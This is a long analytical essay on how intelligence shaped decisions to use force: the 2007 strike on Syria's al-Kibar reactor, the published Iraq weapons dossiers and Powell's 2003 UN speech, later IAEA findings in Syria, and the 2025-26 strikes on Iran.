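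The Mossad then copied photographs from the computer of a Syrian official, reportedly Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. The journalist David Makovsky placed the operation in Vienna in March 2007, while *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, in The National Interest, relies on press reports that placed it in London the year before. Some of the photographs were taken inside the building. They showed what appeared to be North Korean workers and a reactor very like the one at Yongbyon, which had supplied the plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Reactors of this type use graphite to slow neutrons, run on natural uranium and make plutonium efficiently.

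Meir Dagan, the Mossad's chief, showed the photographs to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March and took them to Washington in April, though *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (Abrams, 2013) dates the visit to May. The day after the visit, as officials waited for Bush, Hayden whispered to Cheney that the vice president had been right all along.

Hayden later claimed that the CIA would soon have identified the reactor without Israeli help, because in spring 2007 the Syrians laid pipes to the river for a huge cooling system. He may be right, but by then the Americans had been looking at the building for about three years and it was almost finished.

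### Two teams with opposite orders

Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." These demands conflicted, since every extra expert who checked the evidence might leak it. The CIA's specialists first looked for signs of forgery. They suspected that someone had altered the writing on a lorry in one photograph but judged the rest authentic. They also built a computer model of the building from the pictures, and it matched their other images exactly.

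Analysts then tested other explanations, as Hayden described in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). They considered a conventional power station and a water treatment plant, but neither fitted. They also worked hard on the idea that North Korea had built the reactor for its own use, as a secret replacement for Yongbyon, which it had promised to shut down, before rejecting it.

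The agencies set up two red teams, groups of outsiders to the inquiry who test its conclusions. Nobody had set up such a team in 2002 to argue against the prevailing view of Iraq's weapons. Zenko, in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, reports that one team was a private analyst who had to show that the building was a reactor, without being told where it was. Within days he replied, "That's a North Korean reactor." The other team, drawn from the CIA's own weapons analysts, had to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering whether it was for chemical weapons or rockets, or was a vanity project of Assad's. The best alternative they could find was that Assad had built a fake reactor because, for some reason, he wanted someone to bomb it.

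The second team's failure is better evidence than the private analyst's finding of a reactor, because he had been asked to find one. Still, he recognised the North Korean design without knowing which country he was looking at. Hayden wrote in his memoir that he had also wanted the contrarians to argue that the reactor was not meant to make plutonium for a weapon. But the results Zenko describes are almost entirely about whether the building was a reactor, which was already the strongest part of the case.

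### Hayden's four judgments

Hayden presented the agencies' conclusions to Bush and his advisers that summer. The ratings below are his, and the reasons come from his accounts and Zenko's.

| Judgment | Confidence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs, the cooling system, the failure of every other explanation |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on a nuclear reactor programme for ten years | High | Many separate reports of contacts since the late 1990s |
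| North Korea built the reactor | Medium | Its likeness to Yongbyon, and the apparent North Koreans in the photographs |
| The reactor is part of a nuclear weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of a reprocessing plant or work on a warhead |

The last rating started a dispute that lasted years. Woodward (2011) wrote in the *Washington Post* that Hayden had stressed the rating to discourage an attack, because the intelligence was weak. Hayden denied this in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011). He said he had told the president that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, since Syria would hardly have taken such a risk for anything less and the CIA could think of no other use for it. He said the agencies had "cautiously" chosen low confidence because they could not find the other essential parts of such a programme.

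Hayden therefore told Bush that the reactor was for weapons and that his agency had low confidence in that judgment. Confidence and probability are different things, but if the evidence was poor, Hayden should not have been so sure. More probably, the evidence was better than the rating suggested. Syria had hidden the reactor in the desert. It was of a type suited to making plutonium and, according to the CIA, was not set up to generate electricity. The agencies seem to have based the rating on what they had failed to find, and to have given too little weight to an argument by elimination that nobody had managed to refute.

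Failing to find a reprocessing plant was also weak evidence against a weapons programme, because Syria would have had no spent fuel to reprocess until the reactor had run for some time. Suppose an analyst began 90 per cent sure that the reactor was for weapons, and thought a weapons programme had a 30 per cent chance of already having a plant that American intelligence could detect. A peaceful project would have none. Finding no plant would lower the probability of a weapons programme only from 0.9 to 0.63/0.73, or about 0.86. Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) that he could not understand why the missing facilities had reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where they were.

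### Who wanted what

Bush described three options in his memoir, *Decision Points*. American aircraft could destroy the reactor, a covert team could slip into Syria and blow it up, or Washington could expose it and press Assad to dismantle it under IAEA supervision. The CIA's deputy director, Stephen Kappes, told the White House that sabotage was unlikely to succeed. Some officials favoured a fourth option, letting Israel deal with the reactor.

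Cheney argued for an American strike at a National Security Council meeting in June. He thought it would show that the United States was serious and make its threats more credible. Bush had warned North Korea in October 2006 that it would face serious consequences if it transferred nuclear technology, but North Korea had apparently kept building the reactor. By Cheney's account, Bush then asked whether anyone else agreed with the vice-president, and no one raised a hand. Two people at the meeting told Woodward that Bush had rolled his eyes while Cheney spoke.

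Defence Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice opposed a strike and wanted to go to the United Nations and the IAEA first. Both feared a wider war. Gates also thought that, after Iraq, few people would believe an American case for an attack based on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Bush sided with them. He thought that exposing the reactor would isolate Syria, and that if Assad refused to give it up, the United States could publicly justify using force later.

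Cheney had more support than his account suggests. Abrams and colleagues wrote that some of them had also wanted the United States to attack, although they ranked below the cabinet members who did not raise their hands.

The memoirs also disagree about whether Bush tried to restrain Israel. Bush wrote that Olmert had not asked for a green light and that he had not given one. Gates, who had wanted Bush to warn Olmert firmly, thought that failing to show Israel a red light had in effect given it a green one. According to Daily Alert's summary of the account by Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, Bush ordered his staff to abandon the diplomatic plan and keep absolutely silent so that Israel could carry out its own plan. Zenko instead writes that Israel struck before the United States could put its diplomatic plan into effect. Abrams's version fits the events better, because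 Washington had about two months between Bush's refusal and the attack to expose the reactor but said nothing.

### How much did Iraq decide?

Zenko reports that Bush told Olmert he could not defend attacking another country until his own intelligence agencies were ready to "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, concluded in the Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the misuse of intelligence on Iraq had made the agencies unwilling to support another big military operation based on their reports, and that this constrained Bush.

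Iraq clearly made the agencies more careful. Hayden remarked that they had a poor record on the weapons programmes of "countries bordering the Euphrates River". But Riedel's account makes them sound more obstructive than they were. They endorsed Israel's main finding with high confidence within months, and their director told the president in person that the reactor was for weapons. They gave only one of their four judgments a low confidence rating.

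Bush had other reasons to refuse. Zenko thinks his main concern was the danger to American interests in the region if he ordered another attack on a Muslim country. More than 150,000 American troops were fighting next door in Iraq, where Syria was already helping their enemies. Hayden's officers summed up their aims on a commemorative coin as "No core, no war", meaning that the reactor must never run and that stopping it must not start a regional conflict. (Woodward took the coin as a celebration of having avoided a war on weak evidence.)

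Bush probably believed the reactor was for weapons but did not want the United States to be the country that bombed it. If he had thought the evidence too weak to justify an attack, he should have tried to stop Israel from making one, but by Abrams's account he cleared the way. The Iraq war contributed to his reluctance. It had made the intelligence agencies cautious, tied down the army, and made it hard for any American president to go on television with satellite photographs to justify an attack.

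The memory of Iraq could also make people too sceptical. Joseph Cirincione, a prominent critic of the prewar intelligence on Iraq, dismissed the idea of a Syrian weapons programme, saying that in fifteen years of following the subject he had seen suspicions arise from time to time and come to nothing. Commentary's *Fool Me Once* records that he later admitted his error.

### Olmert's two months

Olmert left a meeting with Bush believing that the Americans would bomb the reactor. When Bush telephoned in July to say that he preferred diplomacy, Olmert replied, by Bush's account, that the strategy was "very disturbing". Exposing the reactor would have warned Assad. Hayden joked that if Assad learned of the investigation, he would clear out the evidence and call the building a daycare centre. Assad could also have loaded the fuel and started the reactor, which would have ended the opportunity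 for a strike.

Israeli military intelligence thought the reactor would start up in about two months. The Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light* sets the deadline at the moment the Syrians loaded fuel into the core, because bombing after that would contaminate the Euphrates. The serious danger would have begun a little later, once the reactor had run, but Israel could not count on learning the exact day of start-up, and fuel loading was the last step it could hope to notice.

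As at Osirak, the deadline for an attack came before Syria could have built a bomb. Hayden said in 2008 that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of starting, according to The New York Sun's *CIA Chief Says Syria Reactor Could Make Two Bombs*. Syria would then have had to separate the plutonium in a plant that nobody had found, and build a weapon. The missing plant was a good reason to think that a Syrian bomb was at least a year or two away, but it was much weaker evidence about the reactor's purpose and did not show how long an attacker could safely wait.

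American officials were vaguer about the start-up date. In a video released in April 2008, when they made the case public, they said the reactor could have begun operating at any time but would probably have needed weeks or months more testing. In the earlier example, waiting for an inspection stopped being worthwhile once the chance of losing the target passed 0.56. Diplomacy through the IAEA and the Security Council had very little chance of getting the reactor dismantled within two months, so the chance that it would start up first was probably well above 0.56.

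Israel used some of the time to check whether the reactor had already run. Makovsky reported that in June Olmert ordered commandos to go within about a mile of the site and collect soil, water and plants that would show this.

The two intelligence chiefs disagreed most over how Assad would respond to a strike. Syria had missiles with chemical warheads that could reach all of Israel. Assad had withdrawn his army from Lebanon in 2005 under international pressure, and Hayden's analysts thought he could not survive another humiliation and would go to war. Dagan expected him to do nothing. Assad had always avoided fighting Israel directly, and a war over the reactor would reveal that he had built it in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without telling even his Russian allies. The same reasoning favored secrecy, since Assad could more easily ignore an attack if nobody boasted about it.

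Israeli jets destroyed the reactor early on 6 September 2007. Israel kept quiet, Syria denied that the site was nuclear, and Assad did not retaliate. Hayden has since said that Dagan was right about Assad and his own analysts were wrong. But one peaceful outcome does not prove that the risk of war was small. Israel's government was relying on Dagan's judgment of Assad, and Israeli cities could have been attacked if he was wrong.

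### What Syria had hidden

Syria cleared away the rubble and buried what was left. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they had come from Israeli munitions, but the agency said the particles' chemical composition did not fit this explanation. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The next month its Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Israel first publicly admitted the attack in March 2018.

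The IAEA's investigation began to make progress again shortly before Assad fell in December 2024. That year the agency took samples at three places connected with the reactor, and a year later it reported particles of processed uranium at one of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised inspectors free access. On 17 July 2026 his government wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited it in August with a team that had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

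They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The Yongbyon reactor's core holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria had roughly one full load. The table compares what American intelligence knew in 2007 with the IAEA's confidential report of September 2026, as news agencies have described it.

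| Part of the programme | American intelligence, 2007 | IAEA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Nearly finished | Almost complete; gas-cooled, with graphite |
| Fuel manufacture | No means of making fuel identified | A fuel plant in Syria, and 55 tonnes of rods |
| Reprocessing | No plant found | No plant reported, but a site linked to "planned reprocessing activities" |
| Warhead work | None found | None mentioned |
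| North Korea's part | Built the reactor (medium confidence) | Not yet investigated |

The fuel is the most important discovery for judging the decisions of 2007. Woodward had listed Syria's apparent inability to make fuel among the reasons for doubt. Lewis wondered in 2011 whether the agencies had privately concluded that Syria could not get a core, which would have been wrong. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said at a press conference in Vienna on 7 September 2026 that the reactor had needed only its fuel to begin operating. The reports do not give the date when Syria made the rods. If it made them before the attack, Olmert's estimate of two months was realistic.

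The reference to reprocessing in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) is more ambiguous. The site also served as a temporary store for construction materials, and plans for reprocessing do not show that a plant existed. But one would expect such plans from a programme that had not yet started its reactor, and they weaken the main reason for the low rating.

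North Korea's role is still officially unresolved. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) notes the reactor's similarity to Yongbyon, but Grossi said he had no mandate to investigate the connection. Lewis pointed out in 2008 that Yongbyon was largely a copy of earlier designs, so Syria might have done more of the work than Washington assumed. In *Syria*, a British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) said the origin of the nuclear material was also still unexplained. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reported that the Board declared Syria back in compliance on 9 September, with no state objecting.

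### Was "low confidence" the wrong question?

Israel and the United States agreed about what the photographs showed but differed over how much harm a Syrian bomb or a strike would do them. If the probability in the earlier formula is 0.86 and the loss from a wrongful strike (F) is 40, a government that puts the loss from leaving the programme alone (M) at 60 should attack unless it expects a successful strike to cause harm (C) of more than about 53. If it puts M at 30, it should hold back once C exceeds about 23. Syria was Israel's neighbour and formally at war with it, so M was larger for Israel. C was larger for Washington because the Americans expected a strike to lead to war, while Dagan did not.

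The United States also had an ally that would probably strike if Washington refused, and Hayden said he had been sure that Israel would destroy the reactor. A government in that position can insist on stronger evidence without bearing the full risk of being wrong. Bush's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what an American president would do with the same intelligence if nobody else were willing to strike.

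The rating was defensible because it reflected a real gap in the evidence. In 2002 the agencies had filled their gaps with assumptions, and a president who heard "high confidence" on all four points in 2007 would not have known that they had no evidence of half of the plutonium programme. Any harm would have come not from the rating itself but from treating it as a verdict on whether to act, as Bush seemed to do in his reply to Olmert. A reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean "probably not", when the man who gave the rating meant "almost certainly, but we haven't found the rest".

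The agencies had two independent teams assess whether the building was a reactor. Other questions were at least as important to Bush's decision, such as whether Assad would go to war if the United States bombed it, and whether he would give it up before it started operating if its existence became public. Neither Zenko nor Hayden describes a comparable test of the prediction that Assad would go to war. That prediction turned out to be wrong, and it probably did more to prevent an American strike than doubts about whether the building was a reactor.

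Waiting for proof of the reactor's purpose would not have helped either. When Grossi spoke in September 2026, he had the cooling system, the fuel and the cooperation of a new Syrian government. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he called the reactor "very efficient" at making material for nuclear weapons but still cautioned that the intentions of the people who built it "cannot be judged".

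## Publishing intelligence to justify force: Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2008

People who read published intelligence cannot question the analysts or see their sources. Bush, by contrast, could ask Hayden what he meant when Hayden told him in 2007 that he had low confidence about the purpose of al-Kibar. In the autumn of 2002, Britain and the United States both published intelligence on Iraq that left out doubts officials could read in the secret versions.

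### The British dossier

On 3 September 2002, Tony Blair commissioned a public dossier on Iraq's weapons, and he presented it to Parliament three weeks later. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's main intelligence assessments for ministers, took charge of the text. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, told the committee's chairman that the dossier's credibility depended on people seeing it as the committee's own work.

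The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons "within 45 minutes of an order to use them". It appeared four times, including in Blair's foreword. The committee had written in a secret assessment of 9 September that Iraqi units could have such munitions ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. That assessment examined how Iraq might fight if attacked, and the report behind the claim was thought to refer to short-range battlefield weapons. The dossier gave no range for these weapons, but said elsewhere that Iraq had missiles able to reach Cyprus, where Britain has bases. Newspapers combined the two claims. The 45-minute claim concerned how fast soldiers could fire weapons they already had, so even if true, it was not evidence that an attack was near. After the war, Britain's foreign intelligence service came to doubt one of the people who had passed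 the report on.

In July 2004, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published his official review of British intelligence on Iraq. He concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them. He called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make clear the committee's warnings about how little intelligence it had. The dossier's introduction said the government was withholding detail to protect its sources, which Butler thought might have led readers to believe the evidence was firmer than it was. Blair may have reinforced that impression by telling Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

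Butler found no evidence that the government had explicitly intended the dossier to make a case for war, and Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told Butler he had read it as a case for inspections. Before publication, Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, wrote that the draft did "nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat", in an email quoted in *Unravelling the Known Unknowns* (Isenberg and Davis, 2004). Blair nevertheless called the threat "serious and current" in his foreword.

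### The American paper of October 2002

The CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress finished voting on war. Officials had started work on it in May at the National Security Council's request, and Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes a draft from July, two months before Congress asked for the National Intelligence Estimate. The paper was supposed to be the public version of that estimate, and officials later merged it with the estimate's declassified parts.

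The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the secret and public versions, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports its findings. The table combines these with Butler's comparison for Britain and the wording on the aluminium tubes, which comes from a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum.

| Subject | Secret version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
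| Britain: quality of the intelligence | "Sporadic and patchy" | It "cannot tell us about everything" but gives a fuller picture |
| Britain: aluminium tubes | Suitable for centrifuges "with some modifications" | No mention of modifications, but a warning that their purpose was unproven |
| US: chemical stocks | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred" tonnes |
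| US: chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| US: aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| US: drones | The Air Force disputes that they are probably for biological weapons | No dissent |
| US: biological weapons | A list of ways Iraq could deliver them | The same list, plus "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

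Intelligence officials told the Senate committee's staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" only for style, because the paper was to represent the whole government. That might explain why they cut "we", but not why "little specific information" was deleted. Neither Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had added the words about the American homeland.

Changing dissenting agencies into "some" specialists was especially misleading. A reader would naturally imagine a few individuals who disagreed with their colleagues, but the dissenters included the department that employs the government's nuclear experts. But at least one exaggeration existed before publication, since the secret estimate already stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

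The public paper also omitted the agencies' judgment that Saddam was unlikely to give such weapons to terrorists unless he was desperate. Tenet put this judgment in a letter to Senator Bob Graham, who read it aloud at an open hearing on 8 October, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Members of Congress therefore had access to one important caveat before they authorised war by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

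### Powell at the Security Council

In December 2002 the National Security Council told the CIA to prepare a public reply to Iraq's weapons declaration. Milestone Documents' *Colin Powell* recounts that officials learned in late January that their work would become the basis of a speech by Powell. The White House chose him for his high standing with the public. Vice-President Cheney's staff and the National Security Council wrote the first draft. According to another press report in the Global Policy Forum archive, Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, had also listed charges that Powell might use, which one senior official called "over the top".

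Analysts in Powell's own department reviewed the text and sent him a memorandum on 31 January objecting to 38 claims. His team removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. The review took out much weak material, but it could not catch Curveball's false reports, because the agencies had accepted them and nobody had told Powell about the doubts over their source.

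On 5 February Powell spoke to the Council for about 90 minutes. He said he was presenting facts and conclusions from solid intelligence. The White House put the text and slides online as *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), under the heading "Denial and Deception".

Powell began with recordings of Iraqi officers. In one, from 30 January, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters mentioned the possibility of "forbidden ammo", reminded a colleague of an order to inspect scrap and abandoned areas, and told him to destroy the message containing the order. Powell presented this as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons from the inspectors. When he repeated the conversation, he added an instruction that was not in the State Department's translation, to "clean out" the areas and make sure nothing was there.

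The recording was genuine, but it was also consistent with an army trying to comply. Two weeks earlier, inspectors had found empty chemical warheads in a storehouse. The Duelfer Report later described a meeting on 25 January at which an Iraqi official told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units had no forbidden weapons. The order to destroy the message suggests concealment, though officers might also have wanted to hide their fear that old munitions would turn up. A listener might have been 70 per cent sure that Iraq was hiding weapons, and thought such a call had an 80 per cent chance of occurring if Iraq was hiding them and a 60 per cent chance if it was clearing up old munitions. If so, the recording should have raised the listener's estimate that Iraq was hiding weapons to 0.56/0.74, or about 76 per cent.

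Powell then showed detailed drawings of lorries and railway wagons fitted out as biological weapons factories. The Americans had no photographs of such vehicles. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, he said that the United States had first-hand descriptions of at least seven of these factories, which could within months make as much poison as Iraq claimed to have made in all the years before the Gulf War. The drawings were accurate only if Curveball was telling the truth. UN inspectors and the Iraq Survey Group checked sites linked to his story and found no such factories. American troops recovered two suspicious trailers in April 2003, but investigators eventually concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

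The third exhibit was a picture of the aluminium tubes. Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about them, but said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges. He did not say that his own department's analysts were among the dissenters. He also argued that Iraq had ordered the tubes to a precision that "far exceeds U.S. requirements for comparable rockets". According to The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018), his analysts had called this claim their main remaining concern two days earlier. The American Mark 66 rocket used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. The IAEA told the Council in March that Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, which explained much of the precision that Powell had found odd.

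### What the briefing changed

Gallup found that 58 per cent of Americans favoured an invasion just before Powell's briefing and 63 per cent just after it. By late February, support had fallen to 59 per cent. The five-point increase may partly reflect sampling error, and support had already risen by six points in the week or so before the briefing.

The briefing changed few positions in the Council. *Security Council United on Need to Disarm Iraq* (Aita, 2003) reported that members agreed Iraq must disarm but differed over how much longer to give it. RFE/RL (2003) reported the same day that China, Russia and France still wanted a political settlement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), most members already distrusted Saddam but believed that inspections and the troops on his borders had contained him. Pictures of hidden weapons could not resolve their dispute over timing, because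 they did not show why the Council had to act in March. Powell tried to supply a reason by linking Iraq to al-Qaeda, a claim based partly on false statements that al-Libi had made under torture.

Powell later said he had believed what he was given for the speech, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *State Dept. warned of errors in case-for-war speech*. Asked whether the errors affected credibility, he replied, "Sure."

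### The photographs from al-Kibar

On 24 April 2008, more than seven months after Israel bombed al-Kibar, American officials briefed several congressional committees and then reporters. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), includes the narration of a video they showed, which combined satellite pictures, a computer model and photographs of the reactor under construction. One photograph showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel, and another showed the tops of the tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged much like those at Yongbyon.

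The officials said they had dozens of photographs taken on the ground, and had matched windows, doors and ducts to satellite pictures of the building. Syria's demolition of the ruin on 10 October 2007 was a further test, because it would have shown if the building had been a warehouse. The explosion exposed heavy concrete structures that corresponded to the reactor vessel, the heat-exchanger rooms and the probable fuel pool in the computer model.

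The published evidence of North Korean involvement was weaker. It included an undated photograph of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant beside the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Syrian number plates showed that they were in Syria, but the picture did not appear to have been taken at al-Kibar, as Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) noted.

Neither the video nor the officials' opening remarks gave confidence levels for the four judgments that Hayden had presented to Bush. The White House wrote in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that it had "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The agencies' low confidence that the reactor was for weapons came out only when reporters asked about the missing reprocessing plant. One official then said that the agencies nonetheless believed it was, and that their confidence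 in North Korea's role in building it had risen since the strike. A colleague said that "previous experience" had taught the agencies to separate evidence from assessment.

Another reporter asked where Syria would have obtained its uranium. An official asked a colleague whether he could share anything, and the colleague answered, "No, sir." The public could not tell whether the government had no information or was protecting a source. Readers of the British dossier could take such silence as a hint of stronger evidence, but in 2008 the missing fuel became one of the main doubts about the American case, according to Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

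### Seven months of silence

The administration said it had kept quiet because public confirmation of the strike might have pushed Syria to retaliate against Israel and start a wider war. By April it thought this risk had receded. It also hoped that disclosure would press North Korea to give a full account of its nuclear work in the negotiations then under way and remind other countries of the danger from Iran.

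The White House had briefed 22 leading members of Congress in September and October 2007. Other members complained of a "veil of secrecy", according to The Washington Times (2008). Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, was among the 22 and had publicly called for every member to receive the information. He had also said the administration's handling of it would make an agreement with North Korea harder to win support for.

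Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, criticised the United States for withholding its evidence, and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it. The IAEA had asked governments for information in October 2007, and its own study of satellite images had been inconclusive, but it received the American evidence only on the day of the briefing.

The delay in sharing the evidence did some harm, but less than the complaint suggests. Syria began removing equipment in mid-September and had buried the remains by late October. Inspectors could have seen the ruins only if Washington had shared its evidence within days of the strike and Syria had let them in. They would have had a much better opportunity before the strike, when the building was intact, but telling the IAEA then would have risked alerting Assad, which Israel feared.

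| | Powell, February 2003 | American officials, April 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Six weeks before the invasion | Seven months after the strike |
| Main evidence | Intercepts, satellite pictures, drawings based mainly on one source | Photographs from inside the building, matched to satellite pictures |
| Caveats | A dispute over the tubes; no doubts about the mobile laboratories | Confidence ratings, given in answer to questions |
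| Independent checking | Inspectors were in Iraq and kept working until mid-March | Syria had demolished and buried the building |

Outsiders therefore had a better chance to check the American claims in 2003, when the evidence was weaker, than in 2008. Washington went to war without making full use of that chance.

### Why a better case met more doubt

Syria immediately used Powell's speech against the Americans. Borzou Daragahi of the Los Angeles Times quoted an editorial in the ruling party's newspaper that said the new pictures recalled Powell and his "dossier of photographs". In an interview reported by The Washington Times, Assad asked why anyone would leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. This was a poor argument, since guns would have drawn attention to a building that Syria was trying to hide, but after Iraq such arguments against American intelligence could still find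 an audience.

Lost trust can make an announcement much less convincing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a building is a reactor, and expects Washington to announce one 90 per cent of the time if it is and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. An announcement would raise their estimate to about 89 per cent. If a past mistake led them to expect false announcements 30 per cent of the time instead, the same announcement would raise their estimate to only about 56 per cent.

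Photographs reduced this problem because specialists could examine them without relying entirely on the government's word. When newspapers first described the pictures, Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) called them "finally, some evidence". The photographs moved the argument from whether there was a reactor to details of its design. Jeffrey Lewis, who ran the site, accepted that the building was a reactor but could not see how the agencies knew it was the same size as the one at Yongbyon.

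The scepticism about Syria also had causes other than Iraq. The agencies had found no fuel supply or reprocessing plant, and the disclosure came at a convenient moment in the talks with North Korea. Some critics, however, thought the agencies had become too timid. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cloak and stagger*, two commentators called the low rating a "bizarre conclusion" and argued that analysts with real evidence should draw the obvious inference. They were right about the reactor's likely purpose, but dropping the rating would have repeated the mistake of 2002. The officials could have avoided much of the confusion by saying at the start that they thought the reactor was for weapons, and then listing what they had not found.

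### Protecting sources and letting others check

Governments have good reasons to withhold intelligence. If the United States had published the al-Kibar photographs in the summer of 2007, Syria would have known that someone had got into its files. But protecting a source can also keep a false report from being checked, as it did when Germany kept the Americans from questioning Curveball.

A government can share leads privately with inspectors instead of publishing them. Before the Iraq war, Britain gave the UN about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. Inspectors examined nine of the sites and found 223 illegally imported missile engines at one and nuclear documents from 1991 at another. They found no chemical or biological weapons. Britain could have used the results to judge which of its sources were reliable, and leads from one source matched the inspectors' discoveries fairly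 well. Butler was surprised that neither ministers nor the agencies had formally re-examined the intelligence as the inspectors kept finding so little.

The American disclosures before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 show that a claim is much easier to believe when others can check it. From late 2021 Washington published estimates of Russia's troop build-up, and outsiders could see much of it in commercial satellite pictures. In early February officials also said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war, but would not publish their evidence. A reporter at the State Department reminded them of Iraq. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one", and acknowledged past intelligence failures.

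The disclosures failed to deter Russia, but the invasion on 24 February proved the main warning right. If Russia had not invaded, the US government would have been embarrassed, but it would not have attacked anyone. Acting on the warning also could not destroy the evidence, as an air strike on a suspected weapons site can.

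## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 10 June 2025 IAEA inspectors visited Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites three days later, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. Inspectors had been measuring Iran's enriched uranium, so neither government had to infer from aluminium tubes or a defector's story that Iran was producing it. The dispute was over what Iran intended to do with the uranium, and how soon.

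### What inspectors could count

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump took the United States out of that agreement in May 2018, and Iran stopped observing it in stages from May 2019. By 2025 Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The table shows its stock of enriched uranium gas, in kilograms of uranium. The figures come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued on 31 May, and its next report in the series, of 3 September.

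| Enrichment | 8 February 2025 | 17 May 2025 | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,927.0 | 2,221.4 | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 3,655.4 | 5,508.8 | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 606.8 | 274.5 | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 274.8 | 408.6 | 440.9 |

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by almost half between February and May 2025. In December 2024 Iran had begun feeding some of Fordow's centrifuges with 20 per cent uranium instead of 5 per cent, which raised the plant's output to over 34 kilograms a month and used up the 20 per cent stock. The June figures are partly estimates, based on how the plants were running before the bombing.

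Since February 2021 Iran had kept IAEA inspectors from monitoring its production of centrifuges, and the agency said it would never be able to work out how many Iran had made. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it was setting up another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it the next day, but the bombing stopped them. Other governments could reasonably suspect that Iran had a small hidden plant, though nobody had shown that one existed.

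### What a breakout time of days measured

The IAEA's figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, therefore said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, according to an AP report in KVNU's *UN watchdog unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium*.

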